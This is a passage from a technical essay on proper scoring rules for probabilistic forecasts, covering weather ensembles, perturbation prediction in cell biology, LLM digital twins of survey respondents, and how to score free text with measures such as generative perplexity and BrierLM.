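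WeatherNext 3 also does well on pooled rainfall, with no systematic loss of skill over larger regions. But its individual samples contain visible artifacts. Rainfall maps show faint hexagons that match the mesh inside the model, and temperatures at stations can jump every six hours, when the model draws new noise. A sample may also be warmer than the ensemble mean across the whole globe. Rasp and colleagues explain that the training score lets the model "cheat" on how points vary together to do better at each point. Ensemble medians and other summaries are largely free of these artifacts, so the artifacts matter most to users who need a single realistic sequence of weather.

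### Scores that separate large and small scales

In July 2026, Lang and colleagues tested whether training scores that take spatial structure into account produce better forecasts. The first experiment compared three versions of AIFS-CRPS at a resolution of about one degree, identical except for the training score:

- the almost fair CRPS at each point
- an energy score that treats the whole global map of a variable as one vector
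- a *graph energy score*, which scores each point together with its nearest neighbours

A local score of the third kind can't detect errors in the relationship between distant places, so the researchers added a small amount of the global energy score to make the total strictly proper. They made eight-member forecasts for 2022 and evaluated them with the fair CRPS. The three did not differ noticeably outside the tropics. In the tropics, the graph version appeared to do best, and the global energy score did somewhat worse than the others. Evaluating the forecasts with an energy score led to the same conclusions.

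In the second experiment, Lang and colleagues tested realism instead of skill. They trained twelve smaller models on different scores and compared the power spectra of the forecasts with those of the reference data. The plain CRPS and the global energy score both controlled small-scale variation poorly. This fits the energy score's weak sensitivity to correlations, and it shows that a score can be strictly proper for the whole map and still do little to get the details right.

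The other ten scores all treated spatial scales explicitly, and all made the forecasts more realistic. Some smoothed each map over distances of roughly 100 to 800 km to split it into layers, from broad patterns to fine detail, and scored each layer. Others converted the map into waves of different lengths and scored those.

At first the wave-based scores did worse than the layered ones. But the layered scores gave extra weight to the small scales of pressure-related variables, which vary so little at those scales that errors there hardly affect an unweighted total. Once the researchers gave the wave-based scores similar weights, the spectra looked very similar. They concluded that the weights can matter as much as how a score accounts for space, or even more.

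The weights in these experiments were rough, untuned estimates, and the models were small and briefly trained. Larger models might learn realistic detail without such help. The skill comparison left out the layered and wave-based scores, so the study doesn't establish whether the gain in realism reduces accuracy.

### Why the average did well in cell biology

Biologists can switch genes on or off in thousands of cells and then measure how active every gene is in each cell. Models trained on these experiments are meant to predict the effects of genetic changes that nobody has tested. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) investigates why many of these models do worse than a simple baseline that, for every genetic change, predicts the average of all the altered cells in the training data. The paper cites several earlier benchmarks with this result, including one in which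 six deep-learning models failed to beat the baseline.

These benchmarks usually average the real cells and the predicted cells separately for each genetic change, then compare the two averages, so variation among the predicted cells is lost before scoring. Squared error favours the overall average in practice because most genes barely respond to any particular change, even though a model that predicted the right average for each change would have an error of zero.

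For example, suppose a benchmark covers 8,192 genes, the number Mejia and colleagues used, and a genetic change raises the activity of 40 of them by one unit. A baseline that misses all 40 effects but is otherwise exact has a mean squared error of 40/8192, or about 0.005. A model that is off by 0.1 on every gene has an error of 0.01, about twice as high, even though it finds all 40 effects.

Mejia and colleagues call this *signal dilution*, and it appears in their simulations. They generated 10,000 datasets and checked which properties affected the baseline's score. Across all genes, the baseline's squared error rose with the share of genes that respond to a change (a correlation of 0.42). The correlation fell to 0.01 when they scored only the genes that had really responded.

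The other common metric, the correlation between predicted and observed changes in gene activity relative to untreated *control* cells, has a separate flaw. If all altered cells differ from the controls in some shared way, the baseline captures that difference and scores well without predicting anything specific. If the shared part has four times the variance across genes of the part specific to one genetic change, the baseline reaches a correlation of √(4/5), or 0.89. In the simulations, this metric rose with the size of the shared difference (a correlation of 0.54) and fell with the number of control cells (−0.48). The second result makes sense because having fewer control cells makes their average noisier, which adds the same error to both the predicted and observed changes.

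### Weighting the genes that respond

Mejia and colleagues propose a weighted squared error. For each genetic change, a gene's weight depends on how clearly its activity differs from its activity under all the other changes. They rescale these differences from 0 to 1, square them to favour the strongest, and then scale the squares to add up to 1. In the example above, if all the weight fell on the 40 responding genes, the baseline's error would be 1 and the model's would be 0.01.

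They also propose a weighted R² that measures changes from the average altered cell instead of from the controls. The baseline predicts no change from that average, so its R² is always below zero. For an upper reference point, they split the real cells for each genetic change in half and use one half to predict the other. A model that matches this result is about as accurate as repeating the experiment.

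Tests on two real datasets confirmed that the baseline loses its advantage under the new metrics. Mejia and colleagues also retrained GEARS, an existing model, with the weighted error as its training loss. They report that its predictions improved and became less like the overall average. Training on this loss should produce some improvement on any metric that uses the same weights.

The weights also have a drawback, because they depend on the outcome. Suppose a gene is equally likely to rise by one unit or stay the same, and it gets ten times as much weight if it rises. The prediction with the lowest expected weighted error is then 0.91, although the mean is 0.5. When an effect is uncertain, a model therefore scores best by exaggerating it. Mejia and colleagues describe an extreme form of this problem in earlier metrics that scored only the responding genes. They point out that a model trained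 on such a metric learns to predict high activity for a gene that responded only once in the training data. Their own weights cover all genes, which reduces the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it.

### Scoring the cells themselves

The weighted error still compares averages. An average rise of one unit could mean a rise of one in every cell, or a rise of ten in a tenth of the cells and no response in the rest. The difference is crucial for a drug that has to affect every cancer cell. *PerturbCellRL* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to match the whole distribution of cells.

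They start from a model trained by flow matching, a method related to diffusion that also minimises a squared error along the path from noise to a finished sample. In a simple example with normal distributions, they prove that this training can produce the right mean but only 75.2% of the right variance, even though the same model could match the distribution exactly with other parameter values.

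Wu and colleagues correct this by giving each generated cell a reward equal to its average distance to the other generated cells minus its average distance to real cells. The reward therefore falls when generated cells crowd together. They prove that, under suitable conditions, following this reward reduces the energy distance between the generated and real populations. In tests on genetic changes and drug combinations, their method matched the real distributions better than any other method they compared.

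One of the two added rewards for biological plausibility penalises cells whose gene activity is unusually far from the average for cells given the same genetic change or drug. This reward stops increasing once a cell is no more unusual than most real cells, so the model earns no extra reward for making every cell close to the average.

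## Do tests of simulated people reward the average answer?

As in cell biology, a baseline that always predicts the average does surprisingly well against language models that simulate survey respondents. In four public datasets, giving everyone the average human answer scored better than using language models that had information about each person. These tests show that scores based on average error reward average answers, but not that they penalise a faithful sampler, because most of the models gave one nearly deterministic answer per person.

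### How researchers score a digital twin

In this field, a *digital twin* is a language model that receives a description of a real person and answers survey questions as that person would. The description may contain a few demographic facts or hundreds of the person's earlier answers. Researchers ask the person and the twin the same new questions, then measure how close the answers are.

The main public resource is Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article on social media. They define a digital twin's accuracy as 1 minus its average absolute error divided by the scale's range. If a person answers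 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by only 0.002, which was not significant. This is partly because the measure leaves little room for improvement over an uninformed answer. If people's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a random draw from the same distribution has an accuracy of 0.67 on average, and always answering 0.5 has 0.75.

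The correlation distinguishes the models better. Peng and colleagues calculated it separately for each outcome, so it measures how well the twins predict which people answer higher than others, not which questions tend to get high answers.

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins from a German household panel and tested them on 183 held-out questions. Their best accuracy was 78.8%, not much above the megastudy's, but their best correlation was 0.590. When they made the models reason before answering, the correlation rose but accuracy did not change.

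### The item mean beats the models

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared published twins with a baseline that uses no information about the person. For each question, or *item*, the baseline predicts the average answer of the other participants. They also subtracted the human item mean from every answer and every prediction, then calculated how much of the variance in people's deviations the predictions explained (the squared correlation).

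| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Deviations explained | Spread relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.4% | 63% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.3% | 58% |
| 2016 US election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% | 99% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.8% | 49% |

SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social-science experiments. The model in the last row was trained on 170 of them and tested on the other 40. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its definition differs slightly between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The last column compares standard deviations across people for a typical question.

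The item mean had the higher accuracy in all four datasets, even though the median is the best constant answer for scores based on absolute error. Ahn and colleagues use the term *item-mean surrogacy* for this pattern, in which much of the accuracy that studies report for simulated individuals comes from predicting how people in general answer each question.

The models did use some personal information. When Ahn and colleagues matched each megastudy participant with predictions made for someone else, the share of deviations explained fell from 4.4% to at most 0.036% across 10,000 reassignments.

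People's answers also vary randomly over time, which no model can predict. Twin-2K-500 repeated some questions after about four weeks, which let the researchers estimate this noise. It made up 38.8% of the variance in deviations. A perfect predictor could explain the other 61.2%, but the model explained 5.3%. Of those 61.2 points, only 6.4 came from people who generally answer higher or lower than others. The other 54.8 were specific to particular questions, and the model recovered about a tenth of them.

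Twin-2K-500 reported that its twins were nearly as accurate as participants were at repeating their own answers. In the reconstruction by Ahn and colleagues, the twins reached 89.0% of that human accuracy, but predicting the mean answer to each item reached 92.6%. The earlier comparison was therefore not evidence that the twins captured much about individuals. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use such simulations, and only six compared predictions with each person's own answers to several questions. None of the six reported an item-mean baseline.

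Most of these models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have not clearly done better on the same data. On the megastudy, GPT-5 explained 2.2% of the deviations and Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%, both less than GPT-4.1. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on Twin-2K-500. Their accuracies ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, below the item mean's 75.56%, although the two teams may have calculated accuracy slightly differently.

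### Why wider predictions can score worse

In three of the four datasets, the models' predictions vary less across people than human answers do. Even so, the models would score better under squared error if they hedged more.

Let V be the variance of people's deviations from the item mean. Suppose a model gets the item mean right, its predicted deviations have s times the human standard deviation, and they correlate with the real deviations at r. Its expected squared error is then

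V(1 + s² − 2rs).

The item mean has s = 0 and an error of V, so the model has a lower error only if s is less than 2r. In Twin-2K-500, r is about 0.23 (the square root of 5.3%), so the best spread is 23% of the human spread, and any spread above 46% does worse than the item mean. The model's spread was 58%, which is above that limit.

The same calculation gives errors 7% to 33% above the item mean's for the four datasets. These figures are rough because they use each dataset's typical spread and ignore errors in the item means. They still agree with the result that the item mean has the lower error on every dataset, and GPT-3, whose spread is nearly human, does worst relative to it. The predictions varied less than a real population's answers, but still more than the models' limited information about each person justified.

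Fine-tuning made this mismatch larger. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers. In the megastudy, the spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the question-specific personal signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance in deviations. It recovered slightly more of people's general tendency to answer high or low (2.2 percentage points, up from 1.6). Its average answers to each item correlated less with the human averages (0.59, down from 0.77), and the typical gap between them grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

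A test that looked only at spread would have counted this as an improvement. Similarly, when Zhang and Ma adjusted simulated twins' answers to personality questions so that the distribution for each question matched a sample of people, the correlations between the twins and their human counterparts consistently fell.

### Spread across people and uncertainty about one person

The description of each person predicts some of the differences between people's answers to a question, but leaves some uncertainty about each individual's answer. The variance of answers across a population is the variance of the mean answers for each description plus the average variance around those means.

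Suppose 40% of the people in the survey example rent. 60% of renters and only 10% of homeowners answer 80, and everyone else answers 20. Overall, 30% of people still answer 80, and the total variance is still 756. The difference between the two groups' averages (56 and 26) accounts for 216 of this, and the other 540 is uncertainty about individuals that remains even if a model knows who rents.

Models can produce the full variance of 756 in different ways. An informed sampler draws 80 with probability 0.6 for renters and 0.1 for homeowners. A *population copier* ignores the description and draws 80 with probability 0.3 for everyone. A third model gives each person a fixed answer, with 80 for an arbitrary 30% of people. All three produce the same histogram. Shuffling the informed sampler's answers between people also leaves the histogram unchanged, but removes their accuracy for individuals.

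Most of the twins that Ahn and colleagues examined could not represent uncertainty about a person through sampling, because the main predictions in three of the four datasets used a temperature of zero. At that setting, a language model gives its most probable answer nearly every time, so nearly all the spread in the predictions comes from differences between the descriptions. Even a perfect model of people's stable answers would then have only 78% of the human spread in Twin-2K-500, because it would leave out the 38.8% of variance that is noise.

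The opposite situation arises in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, where Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order, with 11 language models in place of the participants. The models received each experiment's instructions but no descriptions of individuals, so differences between simulated participants could come only from sampling and from events during the experiment.

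The models often reproduced the direction and statistical significance of the original effects. Qwen-72B, one of the best, did so in seven of the nine experiments. But a simulation can pass such a test more easily if its answers vary little, because the same average difference between two groups is more significant when there is less variation within them.

Zhang and colleagues also compared whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the simulated answers would have to move to match the human ones. In the survey example, this is 0 for either sampler, 18 for always answering 20 and 25.2 for always answering 38. All 11 models' distributions differed substantially from the human ones. For LLaMA-70B, a difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four experiments. In a stock-ordering experiment, people's orders covered a wide range,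 while those of four strong models clustered on a few values. Asking the models to reason first mostly changed their average answers. Adjusting the temperature and other sampling settings improved the distributions more consistently.

### Scoring groups instead of individuals

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests simulated groups directly. It combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas and economic choices. For each question, a model predicts what share of a population, or of a demographic group, chose each option.

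The benchmark uses the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than giving every option an equal share scores 0. With two options and a true split of 70/30, equal shares are 0.2 away from the truth and predicting that everyone chooses the first option is 0.3 away. If the score used this question alone, the second prediction would get −50. (SimBench divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, so the exact number would differ.)

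The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement increased, and on the most divisive questions the models did worse than they had before tuning.

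Here the score rewards the correct spread, so the failure on divisive questions comes from the models' predictions. This failure doesn't show how those models would behave when sampled, because the tuned models stated percentages in words. For the untuned models, the researchers used the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options.

The total variation distance works in SimBench because SimBench has the share of the whole group that gave each answer. If the target is a single respondent, the distance becomes 1 minus the probability the model gave to that person's answer. This is the linear score, which is improper.

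A good group score is also weak evidence that the simulated individuals are realistic. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) includes a baseline that draws each answer independently from the human frequencies for that question. Of the baselines, it matches the distributions best but the correlations between questions worst, since each simulated respondent's answers are unrelated to one another.

### Do these tests penalise sampling?

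Comparing a model's sampled answers with its temperature-zero answers would be the clearest test. Ahn and colleagues did this for some models, with mixed results. Given full personal records, GPT-4.1 explained 4.4% of the megastudy deviations at temperature zero and 3.1% at the default temperature. Given a shorter psychological summary, it explained less at temperature zero (2.5%) than at the default (3.7%). Given only demographic facts, it explained 2.2% at both. Nobody checked whether the answers at the default temperature had the right distribution for each person, so these results can't show how a faithful sampler would score.

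Ahn and colleagues also trained a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, on the Twin-2K-500 records and other participants' answers to each question. It explained 15.4% of the variance in people's deviations from the item mean. If nothing more can be predicted from the records, a faithful sampler with the same information would have a correlation of only 0.154 with those deviations. It would therefore explain 2.4% of their variance, less than half of what GPT-4.1-mini explained, and its squared error would be 69% higher than the item mean's. Subtracting the item mean therefore shows whether a model can tell people apart, but the resulting measure still understates the information a sampler has about them.

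People who repeat a survey are the nearest real equivalent of a well-informed faithful sampler. If the noise on the two occasions is independent, their earlier answer is a fresh draw from the same distribution as the later one. In Twin-2K-500, the two answers' deviations from the item mean correlate at 0.612, so the earlier answer explains 37% of the variance in the later one, while a perfect predictor could explain 61.2%. The earlier answer's squared error is 78% of the item mean's, and the perfect predictor's is 39%. Sampling doubles the error here too, but people know enough about themselves that their earlier answers still predict their later ones better than the item mean does.

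*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) also used a sampled baseline. The study gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked them to complete a 60-question personality test as each person. Its main baseline drew a score at random from a published population distribution. For openness, GPT-4's average absolute error was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for the baseline.

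That isn't strong evidence of personal knowledge. If scores are normally distributed, guessing a random draw gives an average absolute error √2 times as large as always guessing the population mean. If the published distribution had matched these 125 people, always guessing its mean would have given an error of about 0.48, slightly better than GPT-4. Another model, Gemma, had an even lower error (0.47) without seeing any posts. Di Cursi and colleagues included the population mean as a secondary baseline, and they conclude that low average error doesn't establish personalisation.

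They then split people by their true scores. GPT-4's error on openness was about 1.1 for the lowest quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter, so the good average came mostly from people with middling or high scores. Larger errors at the extremes don't by themselves show hedging. A faithful sampler that knew little about each person would also tend to do badly on people with unusual scores, because most of its draws would fall nearer the middle.

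### Scoring repeated draws for each person

The CRPS can separate the informed sampler from the population copier if the evaluator draws several answers for each person and scores them against that person's own answer. The expected scores in the example with renters and homeowners are as follows.

| Model | Share answering 80 | Average absolute error of one draw | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed sampler | 30% | 18.0 | 9.0 |
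| Population copier | 30% | 25.2 | 12.6 |
| 80 for renters, 20 for homeowners | 40% | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Always 20 | 0% | 18.0 | 18.0 |

The histogram can't distinguish the two samplers. Absolute error can, but it ranks the informed sampler level with a model that always answers 20, and behind one that gives each group its most common answer. Only the CRPS ranks the informed sampler first. If the evaluator shuffles the informed sampler's sets of draws between people, the sampler's CRPS rises to 16.2, worse than the copier's, because its predictions for renters are now often assigned to homeowners.

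Such a test needs the copier, which draws from the human answers to each question, as a baseline, because a twin's score is evidence of knowledge about the individual only if it beats the copier's. In the megastudy, GPT-4.1 at temperature zero had a larger absolute error than the item mean, and for fixed answers the absolute error equals the CRPS. Because the CRPS is proper, the copier would have a lower CRPS than the item mean, and therefore than GPT-4.1, without using any information about individuals.

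The evaluator needs to make at least two separate calls for each person and question, and to use the fair version of the score. The megastudy analysis covers 108,160 pairs of a person and a question, so two draws each would take about 216,000 calls. Scoring people's own repeated answers in the same way, as a reference, would require at least three survey rounds, two for the draws and one for the outcome.

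No published study appears to have run this test, although several have run parts of it. *RADIUS* (2026) notes that earlier work measured either individual accuracy or the distribution of a whole population, and that matched answers from real people are rarely available. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) takes two independent answers from each simulated person, but uses them to measure how consistent each one is.

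*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) comes closest. It applies a proper scoring rule to the probabilities that models give for each person's own answers, and compares them with both the frequencies of other respondents' answers (the copier's forecast) and a regression based on the same personal profile. The models it scores this way output probabilities directly, so the test doesn't involve sampling.

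*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also scores predicted distributions against individual answers. On the logarithmic and Brier scores, the language models at best tied with simple statistical baselines and usually did worse. The study also reports the *earth-mover's distance* (also called the Wasserstein distance) between each predicted distribution and the person's actual answer. When the target is one answer, this distance is the first term of the CRPS and leaves out the CRPS's credit for spread, so a model could improve its score by replacing a correct distribution with its median.

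## Can free text from a language model be scored properly?

Strictly proper scores exist for free text too. The logarithmic score works well when the evaluator can see the model's probabilities. An evaluator who has only samples usually has to score a short stretch of text or some summary of its meaning instead of the whole answer.

Free text is difficult to score properly because there are so many possible answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) points out that modern language models have vocabularies of well over 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), and that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of just 20 tokens.

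Suppose a town asks its residents, "What is the biggest problem here?", and 70% complain about rents and 30% about crime, each in their own words. A faithful sampler would produce both complaints in these proportions, with a similar variety of wording.

### The logarithmic score of a reference text

A language model writes one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithmic score of a resident's answer is therefore a sum with one term per token. An evaluator can compute it exactly without drawing samples. *Perplexity*, the traditional measure of language models, is the exponential of the average score per token.

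This works because the logarithmic score is local, meaning it can be computed without the probabilities of all the other texts the resident could have written. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) gives this as the reason the score can be used for natural text. The paper nevertheless adapts the Brier score and another non-local rule into training losses, and reports better output from models with up to 13 billion parameters.

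Dividing each answer's score by its length makes the score improper. Aichberger and colleagues describe this kind of length normalisation as heuristic. Suppose 70% of residents write the single token "Rent" and 30% write one particular ten-token sentence about crime. The division gives the two answers weights of 0.7 and 0.03, so a model gets the best expected score by giving "Rent" a probability of 0.96 rather than 0.7. Dividing the total score of all the answers by their total number of tokens avoids this problem, because that number is the same for every model that splits the text into the same tokens.

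The logarithmic score also leaves out the decoding settings, the rules for turning probabilities into text. Lowering the *temperature*, for example, makes likely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two one-token answers become 0.84 and 0.16, and the expected logarithmic score worsens from 0.61 to 0.68. A benchmark that uses the original probabilities will report 0.61 whatever temperature the product runs at. Settings that remove unlikely tokens would make the score infinite if a resident used one of them. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, therefore treat the decoding procedure as part of the distribution under evaluation.

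Often the evaluator can't get the probabilities. Gruber and Buettner (2024) noted in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* that closed models often don't disclose them. Diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and refine many positions at once, and they can reach the same final text through many sequences of intermediate steps. The text's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences, rather than a simple product. Franca and Tong explain that the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text and the number of steps.

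Models that reason before they answer pose a similar problem, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could have led to it. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) suggest in *Large Language Models* that the reasoning be treated as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity to average over. An evaluator who scores the answer given just one chain of reasoning is not scoring the model's overall distribution of answers.

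Even when the probabilities are available, they apply to exact wordings. Suppose one model produces complaints about rents and crime in the right proportions but, because its style is more formal, gives each resident's wording only a tenth of the probability it should have. This raises its average log loss by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Another model matches the residents' style but gets the proportions wrong, with 30% on rents and 70% on crime. This raises its average log loss by only 0.34 nats, so it gets the better score. That is correct if the aim is to reproduce residents' texts, but misleading if the town wants to know what residents think.

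### Generative perplexity rewards repetition

Perplexity measures how probable human text is under a model. Researchers who build diffusion language models commonly replace it with *generative perplexity*, which measures how probable the model's own text is under another language model, usually GPT-2 Large from 2019. Generative perplexity is easy to compute for any model that produces samples, but unlike ordinary perplexity, it is not a proper score.

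Let G be the distribution of the model's texts and R the distribution of the scoring model. The average of −ln R(x) over texts x from G splits into two parts:

entropy of G + Kullback-Leibler divergence from G to R.

In ordinary perplexity, the entropy term is the entropy of human text, so it is the same for every model. In generative perplexity, it is the entropy of the tested model's own output, which falls when the model produces less varied text. Franca and Tong prove that a model gets the lowest generative perplexity by always producing the one text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. This follows from scoring each sample separately.

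If the scoring model gives "Rent" a probability of 0.7 and "Crime" 0.3, a sampler that matches these probabilities has a generative perplexity of 1.84, while a model that always answers "Rent" has a generative perplexity of 1.43.

To show that this matters in practice, Franca and Tong wrote simple programs that had learned nothing about grammar or meaning. One lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages, in order of frequency, and repeats the list until it has produced 1,024 tokens. Its output is the same every time and begins with a comma, "the", a full stop and "to". They compared this output with real web pages and with text from trained models, including Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters.

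| Source of text | Generative perplexity (lower is better) | Token entropy | MAUVE (higher is better) | Energy distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 | 0.43 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion model) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 | 2.39 |
| Fixed list of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 | 28.60 |

The fixed list beat Plaid on generative perplexity, probably because the list repeats about two and a half times in 1,024 tokens and a language model can predict a repeat almost perfectly. On a collection of shorter news texts, a similar list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, better than the real texts at 56.9.

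Researchers often report the entropy of the tokens within each sample to guard against repetition. The fixed list has the highest entropy in the table because it uses 400 different tokens about equally often. This entropy doesn't measure differences between samples, so it can't be used to detect that all the list's samples are identical. Franca and Tong recommend also measuring how much the token at each position varies from sample to sample. This variation is zero for the list.

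The list scored very badly on both MAUVE and the energy distance. These measures compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human texts, after another model has turned each text into numerical features. They are useful for real models too. CoBit-M had the lowest generative perplexity of the 12 trained models but came last on average across six measures of this kind. With more refinement steps, its generative perplexity improved, but its samples became more alike and moved further from real text.

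These measures suit text that a model writes without a prompt. When the texts answer prompts, the measures can't detect answers that don't fit their prompts, just as a histogram can't show which simulated person gave which answer. An evaluator then needs a score that compares the sampled answers to each prompt with a reference for that prompt.

### BrierLM: two draws and a reference

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, needed such a score because their model, CALM, has no usable probabilities. CALM predicts a vector that represents the next several tokens, rather than predicting the next token. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, turns each chunk of tokens into one vector and converts CALM's predictions back into tokens. With four tokens per chunk, the autoencoder recovers more than 99.9% of tokens correctly,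 and CALM needs a quarter as many generation steps as an ordinary language model.

Vectors can take infinitely many values, so CALM can't list a probability for each. Shao and colleagues train it on the energy score instead. At each step, the model draws eight candidate vectors, which are compared with 100 target vectors for the real text. The targets come from the narrow distribution of vectors that the autoencoder assigns to each chunk, and using 100 of them reduces noise. All 100 represent the same human text, so they provide no information about what else a person might have written.

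The experiments also tested the theory of the energy score. With the usual exponent of 1, a small version of CALM scored 4.70 on the researchers' final measure, where higher is better. It scored 4.30 with an exponent of 1.75 and 0 with an exponent of 2, at which the energy score no longer rewards the right spread. Two draws per step were enough for the model to learn, but it then scored 4.37.

The energy loss can't rank different models, because its size depends on the vectors that a particular autoencoder produces. For evaluation, the researchers return to text and use the Brier score. They take a passage of real text, let the model continue it twice, and calculate

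(1 if draw 1 matches the real text) + (1 if draw 2 matches) − (1 if the two draws match each other).

The value is 1 minus the two-draw Brier score of Frongillo and colleagues, so it is an unbiased estimate and can be computed without probabilities. Higher values are better.

Suppose the real text continues with "mat", and the model gives probabilities of 0.5 to "mat", 0.3 to "sofa" and 0.2 to "floor".

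- At least one draw is "mat" in 75% of cases, and the value is 1. If both are "mat", the two matches with the real text count 2 and the match between the draws takes 1 away.
- The draws are "sofa" and "floor", in either order, in 12% of cases, and the value is 0.
- The draws are both "sofa" or both "floor" in 13% of cases, and the value is −1.

The average is 0.75 − 0.13 = 0.62. The formula for the Brier score gives the same result, 2 × 0.5 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62.

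Scoring only the next token would ignore most of each chunk that CALM produces. Shao and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for runs of one to four tokens, and count a match only if the whole run is identical. They average each of the four scores over the test text, take the geometric mean of the averages and multiply by 100 to get *BrierLM*. Because the averaging comes first, a model with the true probabilities still gets the best value on all four averages.

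To check BrierLM, the researchers compared it with the logarithmic score on ordinary language models, where both are available, at many stages of training. The two had a correlation of −0.966 (negative because a lower logarithmic score is better) and ranked the models almost identically. This is good evidence that BrierLM tracks progress among similar models. The correlation could be weaker for models that differ mainly on rare words, since the Brier score hardly penalises errors in small probabilities.

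By this measure, a CALM model with 371 million parameters scored 5.72, slightly below a standard model's 6.05, but took 44% less computation to train. Larger CALM models scored better.

Because BrierLM is computed from draws, it responds to the decoding settings. Shao and colleagues found that lowering the sampling temperature made draws match both the real text and each other more often. Counting only the matches with the real text would reward the first change and ignore the second. At a temperature of zero, the two draws are always identical, so a model that predicts the next token correctly 40% of the time gets 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. BrierLM takes the geometric mean of four averages, which doesn't make sense when some are negative, so an evaluator studying such settings should report the four averages separately.

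### Why exact matches vanish

The small version of CALM scored 21.8, 6.9, 2.6 and 1.3 out of 100 on runs of one, two, three and four tokens. The scores fall quickly because longer runs have more possible continuations, and they would be even lower for whole sentences.

Suppose a prompt has N equally likely answers and the model samples them faithfully. The model's expected two-draw score is 1/N. A program that strings random words together almost never matches anything, so it scores about 0. To separate the two by two standard errors, an evaluator needs about 12N prompts, which is 12,000 for 1,000 possible answers and 12 million for a million.

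A model that always gives the same one of the N answers gets 2/N − 1, which is close to −1. So for long texts, exact matching still detects a model that keeps giving the same answer, but it can't distinguish good varied text from varied nonsense. BrierLM avoids this problem by scoring only the next few tokens after real text, so it doesn't test whether a model produces a realistic essay when it continues from its own words for several paragraphs.

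One solution is to group answers before comparing them. A classifier could label each answer to the town's question as "rents", "crime" or "other", and the evaluator could then apply the two-draw Brier score to the labels. As in the survey example, the faithful sampler would have a loss of 0.42, and a model that always gave the most common answer would have a loss of 0.6. Baptista and colleagues similarly suggest asking for a yes-or-no response and reducing every text to "yes" or "no" before comparing distributions.

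Grouping by meaning is more flexible. *Semantic entropy*, a method that Aichberger and colleagues review, uses a separate language model to group answers that mean the same thing, then measures uncertainty over the groups. An evaluator can use the same kind of groups to score draws against references.

But the groups must not overlap. Suppose the evaluator uses a language model to judge whether two answers match, and it counts "Rents and crime" as matching complaints about either. A model that always answers "Rents and crime" then matches every resident. Its two draws also match each other, so its Brier loss is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 on every question, better than the faithful sampler's 0.42. The score is no longer proper, because a model does best by hedging in words. Giving each answer exactly one label prevents this, for example by treating "both" as a separate label.

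Grouping leaves differences between answers in the same group unscored. A model can produce each type of complaint in the right proportion while writing in a style no resident would use or giving absurd reasons for the complaints. The classifier will also make mistakes, but these do less harm if the same classifier labels both the residents' answers and the model's, because a faithful sampler's labels then have the same distribution as the residents'.

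### Comparing meanings with embeddings

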